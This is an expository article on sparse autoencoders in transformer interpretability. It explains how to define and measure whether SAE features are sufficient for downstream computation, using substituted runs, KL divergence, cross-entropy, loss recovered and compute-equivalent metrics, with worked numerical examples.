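# Feature sufficiency for downstream computation as a training target for sparse autoencoders

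## Sparse autoencoders and the layers that read their output

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to represent the list of numbers that a larger network holds at one point in its computation. It encodes the list as a few active *features* out of a large set, then decodes those features into an approximation of the original list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation, use SAEs because a single feature often has a meaning a person can state (one might be active only on text in Arabic script), whereas a single raw number usually does not.

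The decoded list almost never matches the original exactly. Some errors don't affect what the later layers compute, while others change the network's answer. The features are *sufficient* for downstream computation when the later layers compute the same result from the decoded list as from the original, within some tolerance. Since 2023, researchers have measured how far SAEs fall short of sufficiency, and some have tried to train SAEs for it directly.

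### Inside a transformer

Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, the example in the online explainer *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*, has 96 layers and a vector of 12,288 numbers for each token.

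A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions: they take something from the vectors of earlier tokens and bring it to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the result the *residual stream*: the running sum of a token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

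$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into the model's next-token probabilities, which add up to one and give its estimate of how likely each token is to come next.

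Here, *activation* means the vector at one layer and one token position. Suppose an SAE works on the residual stream after layer 26 of GPT-3. The *downstream map* is all the computation that follows, with the model's weights held fixed. It consists of the 70 remaining layers and the final conversion to probabilities, and it includes later token positions because attention heads there can draw on the present one. The map is more sensitive to some changes in the activation than to others. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, so a change in one direction may affect that layer strongly while an equally large change in another direction has no effect.

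### Why features and not neurons

Neurons, the individual numbers in an MLP's hidden layer, are poor units for explaining a network because they often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The individual numbers in the residual stream are no better as units, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the model's behavior.

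According to the *superposition hypothesis*, neurons have mixed meanings because a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving each property a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The overlaps between directions cause interference, which stays tolerable as long as few properties are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network that stored five properties in two dimensions, as the corners of a pentagon, once each property was rare enough. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a network has enough neurons for each property to have its own.

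### The autoencoder and its loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, an SAE is a way to look for the directions. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ larger than $n$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes a code $f$ and the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

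Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each feature has a row in the encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and a column in the decoder, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Many papers call features "latents". Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder simple because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

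Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction; its average is the reconstruction error, or MSE. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the code's values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without a constraint like this, a code longer than the activation could copy the activation without explaining anything. A penalty on the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, and as Barez and colleagues explain, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. An SAE could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every value in the code and doubling every decoder column. Researchers usually prevent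 this by fixing the decoder columns at length one.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty and used squared error alone as the loss. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. Both forms are still in use. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reviews SAEs in terms of the same two losses, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on reconstruction plus a sparsity term.

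A small example shows what these losses reward. The activation is $x = (3,\ 0.4)$, and four features have decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. The encoder rows are the same four vectors, $b_d$ is zero, and every feature has an encoder offset of $-0.5$. Multiplying $x$ by the encoder rows gives 3, 0.4, −3 and −0.4. The offset lowers these to 2.5, −0.1, −3.5 and −0.9, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is $f = (2.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = 2.5 \times (1, 0) = (2.5,\ 0)$, and the squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.41$.

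With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $0.41 + 2.5 = 2.91$. The code $(3,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$ reconstructs the input perfectly, but its loss is higher, at 3.4. The penalty has shrunk the large component from 3 to 2.5 and removed the small one. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ and no offset keeps the score of 3 and returns $(3,\ 0)$, with a squared error of 0.16. This avoids the shrinkage, which is one of the reasons Gao and colleagues give for using TopK, but it still removes the 0.4 component.

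### The substituted run

Researchers test whether the missing part matters to the downstream map by running the model twice on the same text. In the first run, they leave the model unmodified and save the activations at the chosen layer and the final next-token probabilities. They then pass each activation through the SAE to get its reconstruction. In the second run, they replace the activation at every token position in the chosen layer with its reconstruction and let the remaining layers finish with their weights unchanged. Finally, they compare the two sets of probabilities. The test is strict when the SAE sits on the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on travels through the stream, so what the SAE drops cannot reach the later layers by another route.

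Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) use the same procedure for steering in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They raise the value of one feature, such as one for cats, decode the altered code, and put the result back into the model to change what it writes.

In the small example, suppose the rest of the model is a single step that computes logits for two tokens, A and B, and that A's logit exceeds B's by five times the second number of the activation. In the original run the gap is $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12. In the substituted run the second number is zero, so the gap is zero and each token gets a probability of 0.5.

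*KL divergence* measures how far the new probabilities $q$ are from the original ones $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence here is $0.88 \ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 \ln(0.12/0.5)$, or about 0.33. It is never negative, and it would be zero if the two runs gave identical probabilities.

*Cross-entropy* compares a prediction with the text instead of with the original model. For one token it is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If A came next, cross-entropy rises by 0.566, from 0.127 in the original run to 0.693 in the substituted one. If B came next, it falls from 2.127 to 0.693, because the damaged model happened to be less confident in A. Cross-entropy is therefore informative only when averaged over a lot of text. Gao and colleagues report the difference between the two runs instead of the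 raw value, since even a perfect reconstruction would give the original model's cross-entropy and not zero.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) measured an increase of similar size in a real model in an early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so cross-entropy rose by $\ln(40/25)$, or about 0.47.

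Any such figure should be reported with a third number, *L0*, the average number of features active per token. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* gives fewer than 100 active features as the usual aim for a model of GPT-3's size and a code of 49,152 features. A higher L0 generally reduces the error, so an SAE can score better on KL divergence or cross-entropy merely because its codes are less sparse.

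### What the usual loss leaves out

Neither the L1 loss nor the TopK loss has a term for what the later layers do. In the example, the TopK reconstruction $(3,\ 0)$ keeps 98% of the activation's squared length but loses the only part the prediction depends on. A reconstruction of $(2.6,\ 0.4)$ would leave the probabilities exactly as they were, but its error would count the same in the training loss, because its squared error is also 0.16.

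SAEs are usually trained without using the model's later layers. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on text, saved the activations of one layer, and trained the SAE on them, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. A loss that depended on the model's output would require running the rest of the model during training, and *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* gives that extra computation as one reason why SAEs don't usually use such a loss.

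Bricken and colleagues also saw an advantage in making "no use of the downstream effects" of features during training, because they could then use those effects as an independent check. The features they examined closely did well on this check. Removing the Arabic-script feature, for instance, made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. But they acknowledged that an SAE trained only on activations could in theory learn structure in the text that has no bearing on what the network does. To gauge how much this might happen, they trained another SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. It still learned clear features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", although most of its other features made little sense. A feature can therefore be easy to name without reflecting anything the model has learned to compute.

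This matters because a limited dictionary cannot reconstruct activations perfectly. With 100 active features in a space of 12,288 dimensions, the SAE can reach only a small part of the space at any token, and real activations generally lie outside it. Adding features reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, and GPT-4 still predicted text less well when the SAE's reconstructions replaced them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that growing the dictionary without limit ends with one feature for every data point, and such a dictionary is much harder to learn anything from.

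Every usable SAE discards something, and under the usual loss, what it discards depends on how large a direction is and how often it appears. If a direction of length 3 appears in one token out of ten thousand, leaving it out adds roughly $9/10{,}000$, or 0.0009, to the average squared error. This increase is the same whether the later layers ignore the direction or depend on it entirely for the answer. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a different target, the change in the model's outputs, which later became the basis of end-to-end training.

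## What it means for features to be sufficient

Let $a$ be an activation (the $x$ of the autoencoder's equations), $z$ the code that the SAE computes from it, $g$ the decoder, and $F$ the downstream map. The features are *exactly sufficient* on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set,

$$F(g(z)) = F(a).$$

Both sides use the same frozen $F$, and the distance between $g(z)$ and $a$ doesn't matter. In the earlier two-number example, the reconstruction $(2.6,\ 0.4)$ is exactly sufficient and $(3,\ 0)$ is not.

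SAEs in practical use don't meet this condition on real text. An approximate version needs a measure of difference $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(F(a),\ F(g(z))\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. If $F$ ends in next-token probabilities, $D$ is usually the KL divergence. If it ends in a vector, $D$ is usually the squared distance. The reconstruction $(3,\ 0)$ had a KL divergence of 0.33, so it is sufficient at a tolerance of 0.5 and insufficient at 0.1. Nothing in the mathematics fixes the right tolerance, and a claim of sufficiency means little until it comes with one. Work on circuits, the subsets of a model's components that carry out a particular task, uses a definition of the same form: *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation $\eta$-faithful if its output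 stays within an error of $\eta$ of the circuit's output across the task's inputs.

### Forerunners in statistics and concept explanations

The term comes from statistics. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, called a statistic (a quantity calculated from a sample) sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter of interest. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, a commentary on Fisher's paper, describes an early case in which Fisher showed that the average squared deviation contained all the sample's information about the spread of a normal distribution. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had claimed that the average absolute deviation gave the best estimate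 of the spread.

Fisher's general aim was to reduce data to a few quantities that keep the relevant information and exclude the rest, and what is relevant depends on the question. For example, a normal population of two correlated variables usually takes five parameters to describe (two means, two standard deviations and a correlation), but an investigator may want only the correlation. For an SAE, the activation corresponds to the sample, the code to the statistic, and the result of the downstream map to the parameter. The analogy is imperfect because a statistician can apply any formula to a sufficient statistic, whereas a frozen network has only its own weights. A code may therefore contain all the relevant information in a form that the network can't use.

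Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied Fisher's idea to image and text classifiers. Their concepts are directions in activation space, and an input's concept scores measure how closely the activations of its parts align with those directions. They call a set of concepts *complete* when the scores are sufficient statistics for the model's prediction. To measure this, they train a small network to map the scores back into activation space, feed the result to the classifier's frozen later layers, and count how often the predicted label is correct:

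$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concept scores} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the original model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts support as many correct predictions as the full activation. On a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts reached 0.97. But accuracy is measured against the true labels, so the score doesn't measure agreement with the model. If the original model and the concept version are each right on 90% of reviews, the score is 1, but they may disagree on up to 20% of reviews. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this problem by comparing the outputs directly.

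Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which no feature helps without the others. Several independent yes-or-no properties each hold half the time, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them hold. Someone who knows all but one of the properties can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last property raises it to 1. Because sufficiency is a property of a set of features, scoring the features one at a time can't establish it.

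### Choices the definition leaves open

Two researchers can test the same SAE and correctly reach different conclusions about whether its features are sufficient, because each chooses $F$, the inputs and how to average.

Researchers first have to decide which part of the model's computation should stay the same. It could be the next component (one MLP, say), the whole next layer, all the later layers, or the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train one kind of SAE to match only the output probabilities and another to match the activations of the later layers as well.

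The reader may also be frozen or refitted. A refitted readout is a new linear predictor trained on the reconstruction, and it can succeed where the model's own weights fail. Suppose the reconstruction is the original activation rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(3,\ 0.4)$ becomes $(-0.4,\ 3)$. A new predictor can learn the rotated coordinates and lose nothing. The frozen model still multiplies the second number by five, which makes the logit gap 15 instead of 2. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this for a standard kind of regularized linear predictor. If all such predictors, once refitted, give the same predictions on the reconstructions as on the originals, then the reconstructions are the originals up to a rotation or reflection. *Functional sufficiency* is the version with frozen weights. The test by Yeh and colleagues falls between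 the two, since the classifier's later layers stay frozen but a newly trained network supplies their input.

Features can be sufficient on one set of inputs and insufficient on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an SAE can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in its training data. One merged feature can be sufficient on that data, but if later layers treat the two properties differently, it fails on inputs where only one of them is present. Braun and colleagues define a feature's functional importance by the model's behaviour on its training distribution, so their definition excludes such inputs if they fall outside that distribution.

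An average can hide a large failure even on inputs the researcher included. An average KL divergence of 0.01 could mean 0.01 on every token, or zero on 999 tokens and 10 on the thousandth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a geometric example of total failure. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at a time, a simple decoder with a ReLU recovers its value exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features. If this happens rarely, it barely changes the average error. A worst-case definition uses the largest value of $D$ over the inputs instead of the average, so one such token is enough to violate it.

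Finally, the researcher can substitute the reconstruction at one token position or at all of them. Suppose two positions both carry a person's name and a later attention head can copy it from either. Dropping the name at one position does no harm, but dropping it at both removes it from the computation. An SAE that drops the name would therefore pass a test at single positions but fail when it runs on the whole text. Errors at several places can also cancel, as Kůr and colleagues observed in an image classifier whose final part averages over locations in the picture.

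### Exact reconstruction and exact output

An exact reconstruction is sufficient for any reader that follows it. Write $a_\ell$ for the activations after layer $\ell$ at all token positions, $\hat{a}_\ell$ for their values in the substituted run, and $f_{\ell+1}$ for the function that the next layer applies. If $\hat{a}_\ell = a_\ell$, then

$$\hat{a}_{\ell+1} = f_{\ell+1}(\hat{a}_\ell) = f_{\ell+1}(a_\ell) = a_{\ell+1},$$

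because the layer has the same weights and receives the same input in both runs. The same step then applies to the layer after that, and so on up to the output probabilities. The argument can start at any layer. Once two runs agree on the whole residual stream at some depth, they agree from there on. It does need agreement at every position the later layers draw on.

The converse fails because a function can give the same result for different inputs. A ReLU turns both −1 and −4 into zero, and adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Equal outputs also don't imply equal activations in the intermediate layers. If the last step of a network adds two numbers, $(1,\ 4)$ and $(2,\ 3)$ both give 5. Braun and colleagues saw this as a risk of training on the output alone, because a substituted run might reach the right probabilities by a different pathway through the later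 layers.

For approximate reconstruction, Kůr and colleagues prove a bound. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if its results never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between its inputs. When the frozen reader has this property,

$$\text{output error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

with both errors measured as root mean squares. In the small example, the logit gap is five times the second number, so $L = 5$ for the gap. The reconstructions $(3,\ 0)$ and $(2.6,\ 0.4)$ are both at a distance of 0.4 from the activation, and the bound for both is $5 \times 0.4 = 2$. The first reaches it, since the gap falls from 2 to 0. The second leaves the gap unchanged.

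The bound is loose because $L$ reflects the direction to which the reader is most sensitive, and errors may lie in other directions. Kůr and colleagues measured how loose it was on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using several kinds of autoencoder, including an SAE. The output error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth before the network averages over image locations. They found that the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions to which the rest of the network was insensitive. For a deep stack of layers, one can multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product is rarely useful because it grows so quickly with depth, reaching about 790 for seventy layers with a constant of 1.1 each.

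They also relate the frozen reader to the refitted one. Let the best refitted error be the smallest output error that any function of the code could achieve. Then

$$\text{best refitted error} \le \text{frozen error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by the frozen reader is one of the functions of the code. The gap between the first two quantities measures what the code contains but the frozen network can't extract. This gap was small in ResNet-50, where the best new readers Kůr and colleagues could train reduced the error by at most about 9%. But that is weak evidence about language models, because the reader in ResNet-50 was little more than a single linear layer.

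### What the residual stream carries forward

In a transformer, matching the next layer is much closer to reconstruction than the general argument suggests. Write $u(a)$ for everything that the next layer's components add to the residual stream, so that the stream after the layer is $a + u(a)$. If the SAE returns $a + e$, where $e$ is its error, the stream in the substituted run is $a + e + u(a + e)$. The two runs then differ by

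$$e + \big[u(a+e) - u(a)\big].$$

The stream after the next layer still contains the full original error, plus the change it causes in the components' outputs. The error would cancel only if that change were exactly $-e$. If the length of the bracketed change is always at most $c\lVert e \rVert$, with $c < 1$, then by the triangle inequality the streams differ by at least $(1-c)\lVert e \rVert$. With $c = 0.5$, a difference of 0.1 after the next layer would mean that the reconstruction was off by at most 0.2. A loss that compares the whole stream one layer later is therefore largely a reconstruction loss.

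Comparing only what a component computes is a much weaker requirement. Suppose the next component adds $(0,\ 5a_2)$ to the stream, where $a_2$ is the second number of the activation. It adds $(0,\ 2)$ for both the original $(3,\ 0.4)$ and the reconstruction $(2.6,\ 0.4)$, so the reconstruction is exactly sufficient for this component. The streams after the component are $(3,\ 2.4)$ and $(2.6,\ 2.4)$, which still differ by 0.4 in the first number, as they did before.

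That difference may matter ten layers later if another component depends on the first number. So exact sufficiency for the next component does not guarantee the right output, but an exact match of the next layer's whole stream does. However, matching the whole stream takes more features. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their later-layer terms may encourage the SAE to learn less functionally important features. One reason is that these terms penalize errors that the stream passes along, even in directions no component uses.

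### Two directions and one feature

A small calculation shows how far activation error and output error can diverge. An activation has two independent parts, $a_1$ with variance 9 and $a_2$ with variance 1, and both have mean zero. The next layer computes

$$y = 0.1a_1 + 3a_2 .$$

The SAE has only one feature, which for simplicity can be positive or negative. If the feature records $a_1$, the reconstruction is $(a_1,\ 0)$. The activation error is the variance of $a_2$, which is 1. The layer's result lacks the term $3a_2$, so its average squared error is $3^2 \times 1 = 9$. If the feature records $a_2$ instead, the activation error is 9, but the layer's result lacks only $0.1a_1$, so its average squared error is $0.1^2 \times 9 = 0.09$.

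| What the feature records | Reconstruction | Activation error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(a_1,\ 0)$ | 1 | 9 |
| $a_2$ | $(0,\ a_2)$ | 9 | 0.09 |
| $0.1a_1 + 3a_2$ | $(0,\ a_2 + a_1/30)$ | 9.01 | 0 |

Squared-error training picks $a_1$ because it accounts for 90% of the activation's variance, but $a_1$ accounts for only 1% of the variance of $y$. At a tolerance of 0.1 on the squared output error, $a_2$ alone is sufficient and $a_1$ alone is not.

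The SAE in the last row of the table has the lowest output error of the three, zero, but the largest activation error. Its encoder computes the layer's result in advance, and its decoder places that result where the layer will recover it exactly. But the feature mixes two independent quantities, and its value doesn't reveal either of them. An SAE can therefore be perfectly sufficient for a narrow downstream computation without separating the directions that a researcher hoped to find.

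If we replace the linear layer with one that outputs 1 when $a_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, only the sign of $a_2$ matters. A one-bit code that records the sign, with reconstructions $(0,\ 1)$ and $(0,\ -1)$, is then exactly sufficient. If $a_2$ follows a normal distribution, this code's activation error is about 9.40, higher than any in the table. The same code would do badly with the linear layer, with an output error of about 3.73.

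A threshold can also make a good reconstruction fail. If $a_2$ is 0.005 and the SAE returns −0.005, the reconstruction is off by only 0.01, but the layer's result flips from 1 to 0. A function with a jump like this has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound by Kůr and colleagues doesn't apply.

### Sparsity and the trivial solutions

A plain copy of the activation is trivially sufficient, and the sparsity constraint is there to prevent such a copy. If $z = a$ and the decoder $g$ returns its input unchanged, then $F(g(z)) = F(a)$ for every downstream map $F$ and every input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the same problem for circuits, since every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself.

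An ordinary SAE can make such a copy if nothing keeps its code sparse. It needs two features for each number in the activation, one active when the number is positive and the other when it is negative. GPT-3's vectors would need 24,576 features, half as many as in the dictionary mentioned earlier. About 12,288 of them would be active on a typical token, while the usual target is fewer than 100. Sufficiency is therefore informative only when combined with a limit on the number of active features.

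Sparsity alone doesn't rule out the opposite extreme, a code that contains only the result of the downstream computation. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is *minimal* if one can calculate it from any other sufficient statistic. For a fixed downstream map, the minimal code amounts to the result $F(a)$, because every sufficient code determines that result. An encoder with unlimited power could have one feature for each distinct prediction and activate one per token. This code would be as sparse as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but it wouldn't show what information the model used to make the prediction. The feature $0.1a_1 + 3a_2$ is a small example of this.

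It helps that a standard encoder is generally too simple to compute in advance what dozens of later layers would compute. But if the downstream computation is nearly linear, as in the calculation with two directions, even this encoder can compute its result in advance.

### Necessity and mechanism

Features can be sufficient without being necessary. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces it. The substituted run keeps the reconstruction and discards the error, so it tests only whether the features are sufficient.

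A test of necessity does the reverse. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, remove the reconstruction and leave the average activation plus the SAE's error:

$$a \ \leftarrow\ \mathbb{E}[a] + \big(a - g(z)\big).$$

They then compare the drop in performance with the drop from using the average alone. If the error adds nothing useful, the two drops are the same. If performance drops less with the error present, the error contains information that helps with the task.

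A feature can be sufficient without being necessary when the activation contains redundant information. Suppose an activation contains the same positive number twice, $(s,\ s)$, and the next layer returns the larger entry. A feature that records only the first copy gives $(s,\ 0)$, and the layer still returns $s$, so the feature is sufficient. Removing that feature leaves $(0,\ s)$, and the layer again returns $s$, so the feature isn't necessary. In the odd-or-even example by Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, every property is necessary and none is sufficient alone.

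*Complete* has a stronger meaning for circuits than for concepts. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a complete circuit contains all the parameters that affect a behaviour, which makes it both necessary and sufficient. A code that records only one of two identical copies would not be complete in this sense, though it could score 1 on Yeh and colleagues' measure. *Bigram Subnetworks* also treats minimality as a separate property of an ideal circuit.

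*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful activation patching does not show that a researcher has found the mechanism behind a behaviour. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the activations of some components and observes that the behaviour changes. This shows that intervening on those components is sufficient to shift the output on average, but other components may pass the same test. The SAE definition uses "sufficient" differently, to describe features that keep the output the same, but the objection still applies because other features may also meet that definition.

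Sufficient features may still not play the part in the model's computation that a researcher assigns to them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. A lookup table and a long-multiplication routine may give the same product for every pair of two-digit numbers, but a description of the table doesn't explain the routine. Functional sufficiency at the output is a form of behavioural faithfulness. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient.

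Shi and colleagues sort these claims into six levels by the evidence each needs. The first three concern whether an activation contains a property, whether a decoder can read it accurately, and whether a method has found the property's own direction. The fourth, *functional substitution*, is sufficiency in the sense of the substituted run. The fifth requires that changing a feature affect behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires that an account in terms of features predict the results of interventions not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues do not assume that meeting one level implies meeting those below it, and they note that a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

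Requiring a match at every later layer rules out many alternative pathways, because the frozen components then compute the same results as before. But such a match doesn't show that the features are the units the model uses. For example, an exact copy of the activation matches at every later layer, but its features are the individual numbers of the residual stream, which are an arbitrary choice of units.

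## How sufficiency is measured in a trained autoencoder

Researchers usually compare the substituted run with the original run using a single average. The same SAE can look nearly perfect by one average and poor by another.

### Cross-entropy increase and KL divergence

The cross-entropy increase is the difference between the two runs on the same text:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}} .$$

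Cross-entropy counts only the token that came next, whereas KL divergence covers every possible token. In the example with tokens A and B, cross-entropy rose by 0.566 if A came next and fell by 1.434 if B did. Weighting these changes by the original probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, gives 0.33, which is the KL divergence. So if text followed the model's original probabilities exactly, the average rise in cross-entropy would equal the average KL divergence.

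Real text doesn't follow the original model's predictions exactly, so the predictions can change a lot while cross-entropy stays the same. Suppose A and B are equally common as the next token in some context. The original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the substituted run swaps the two. Cross-entropy averages 0.916 in both runs, but the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.83.

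Cross-entropy can even fall when reconstructions replace the model's activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a change of −0.197, which means the model predicted text better from the reconstructions. The method chooses a layer using the actual next token, which might have leaked the answer, but the change was still −0.206 when it used the model's own top prediction instead. Reconstructions that improve prediction in this way are not sufficient, because the later layers no longer compute what they computed from the original activations.

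KL divergence would register that change, but it is less sensitive to an unlikely token becoming likelier than to the reverse. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.05 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.05. If the probability instead falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, the divergence is 0.26. An SAE could therefore make a model 500 times as likely to write a wrong word and barely affect the score.

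### Loss recovered

Neither measure has an obvious scale, so many papers compare the damage from the SAE with the damage from a cruder change. The usual one is zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. The result is the fraction of *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}} .$$

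A score of 1 means no increase in cross-entropy, and 0 means the SAE does no better than replacing the activations with zeros. In the *ScopeSAE* experiment, the score was above 1.

Gao and colleagues object that the zero baseline lets even a poor SAE score well. Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, along with the token's identity. Cross-entropy then becomes so high that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The table shows what three SAEs would score if the baseline raised cross-entropy by 10 or by 5. One is the SAE by Cunningham and colleagues that raised perplexity from 25 to 40, and the other two are worse.

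| Cross-entropy increase | Perplexity (originally 25) | Score, baseline costs 10 | Score, baseline costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 40 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.94 | 64 | 91% | 81% |
| 2.00 | 185 | 80% | 60% |

With the harsher baseline, doubling the damage lowers the score by only about five points. The damage from the baseline itself also varies between models and layers, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal damage.

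*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with its average over the batch rather than with zeros. Zeros can give later layers inputs outside their normal range, so some of the resulting loss doesn't come from missing information. The average keeps what all tokens have in common, so the SAE is credited only for preserving what is specific to each token.

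Scores based on KL divergence have the same baseline problem as those based on cross-entropy. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the KL score from the SAEBench evaluation suite, which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's KL divergence to that of zero ablation. This score can't exceed 1, but zero ablation still inflates the denominator.

### Damage as lost pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues propose a scale that needs no ablation. They estimate how much pretraining compute would produce a language model with the same cross-entropy as the substituted run, and report that compute as a fraction of what the original model used. The estimate requires a curve relating compute to loss, which a developer can fit by training models of several sizes in the same way.

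"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that when reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that sets the activations to zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cross-entropy is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, and that the original model's cross-entropy is 2.0. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a cross-entropy of $2.0 \times 10^{0.05}$, or about 2.24. If zero ablation raised cross-entropy by 13.6, an autoencoder that raised it by 0.24 would recover 98.2% of the loss, yet the resulting model would only match the one trained with a tenth of the compute. The two measures differ this much because a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute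 late in training.

The compute figure still has the limits of cross-entropy. A model trained with a tenth of the compute may make different mistakes from GPT-4 with an SAE inside it, even if their average losses agree. The 10% figure also applies only to one location, five-sixths of the way through the network, and to contexts of 64 tokens. Few researchers outside the large developers have the family of models needed to fit the curve of loss against compute.

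### Sufficiency and necessity on one task

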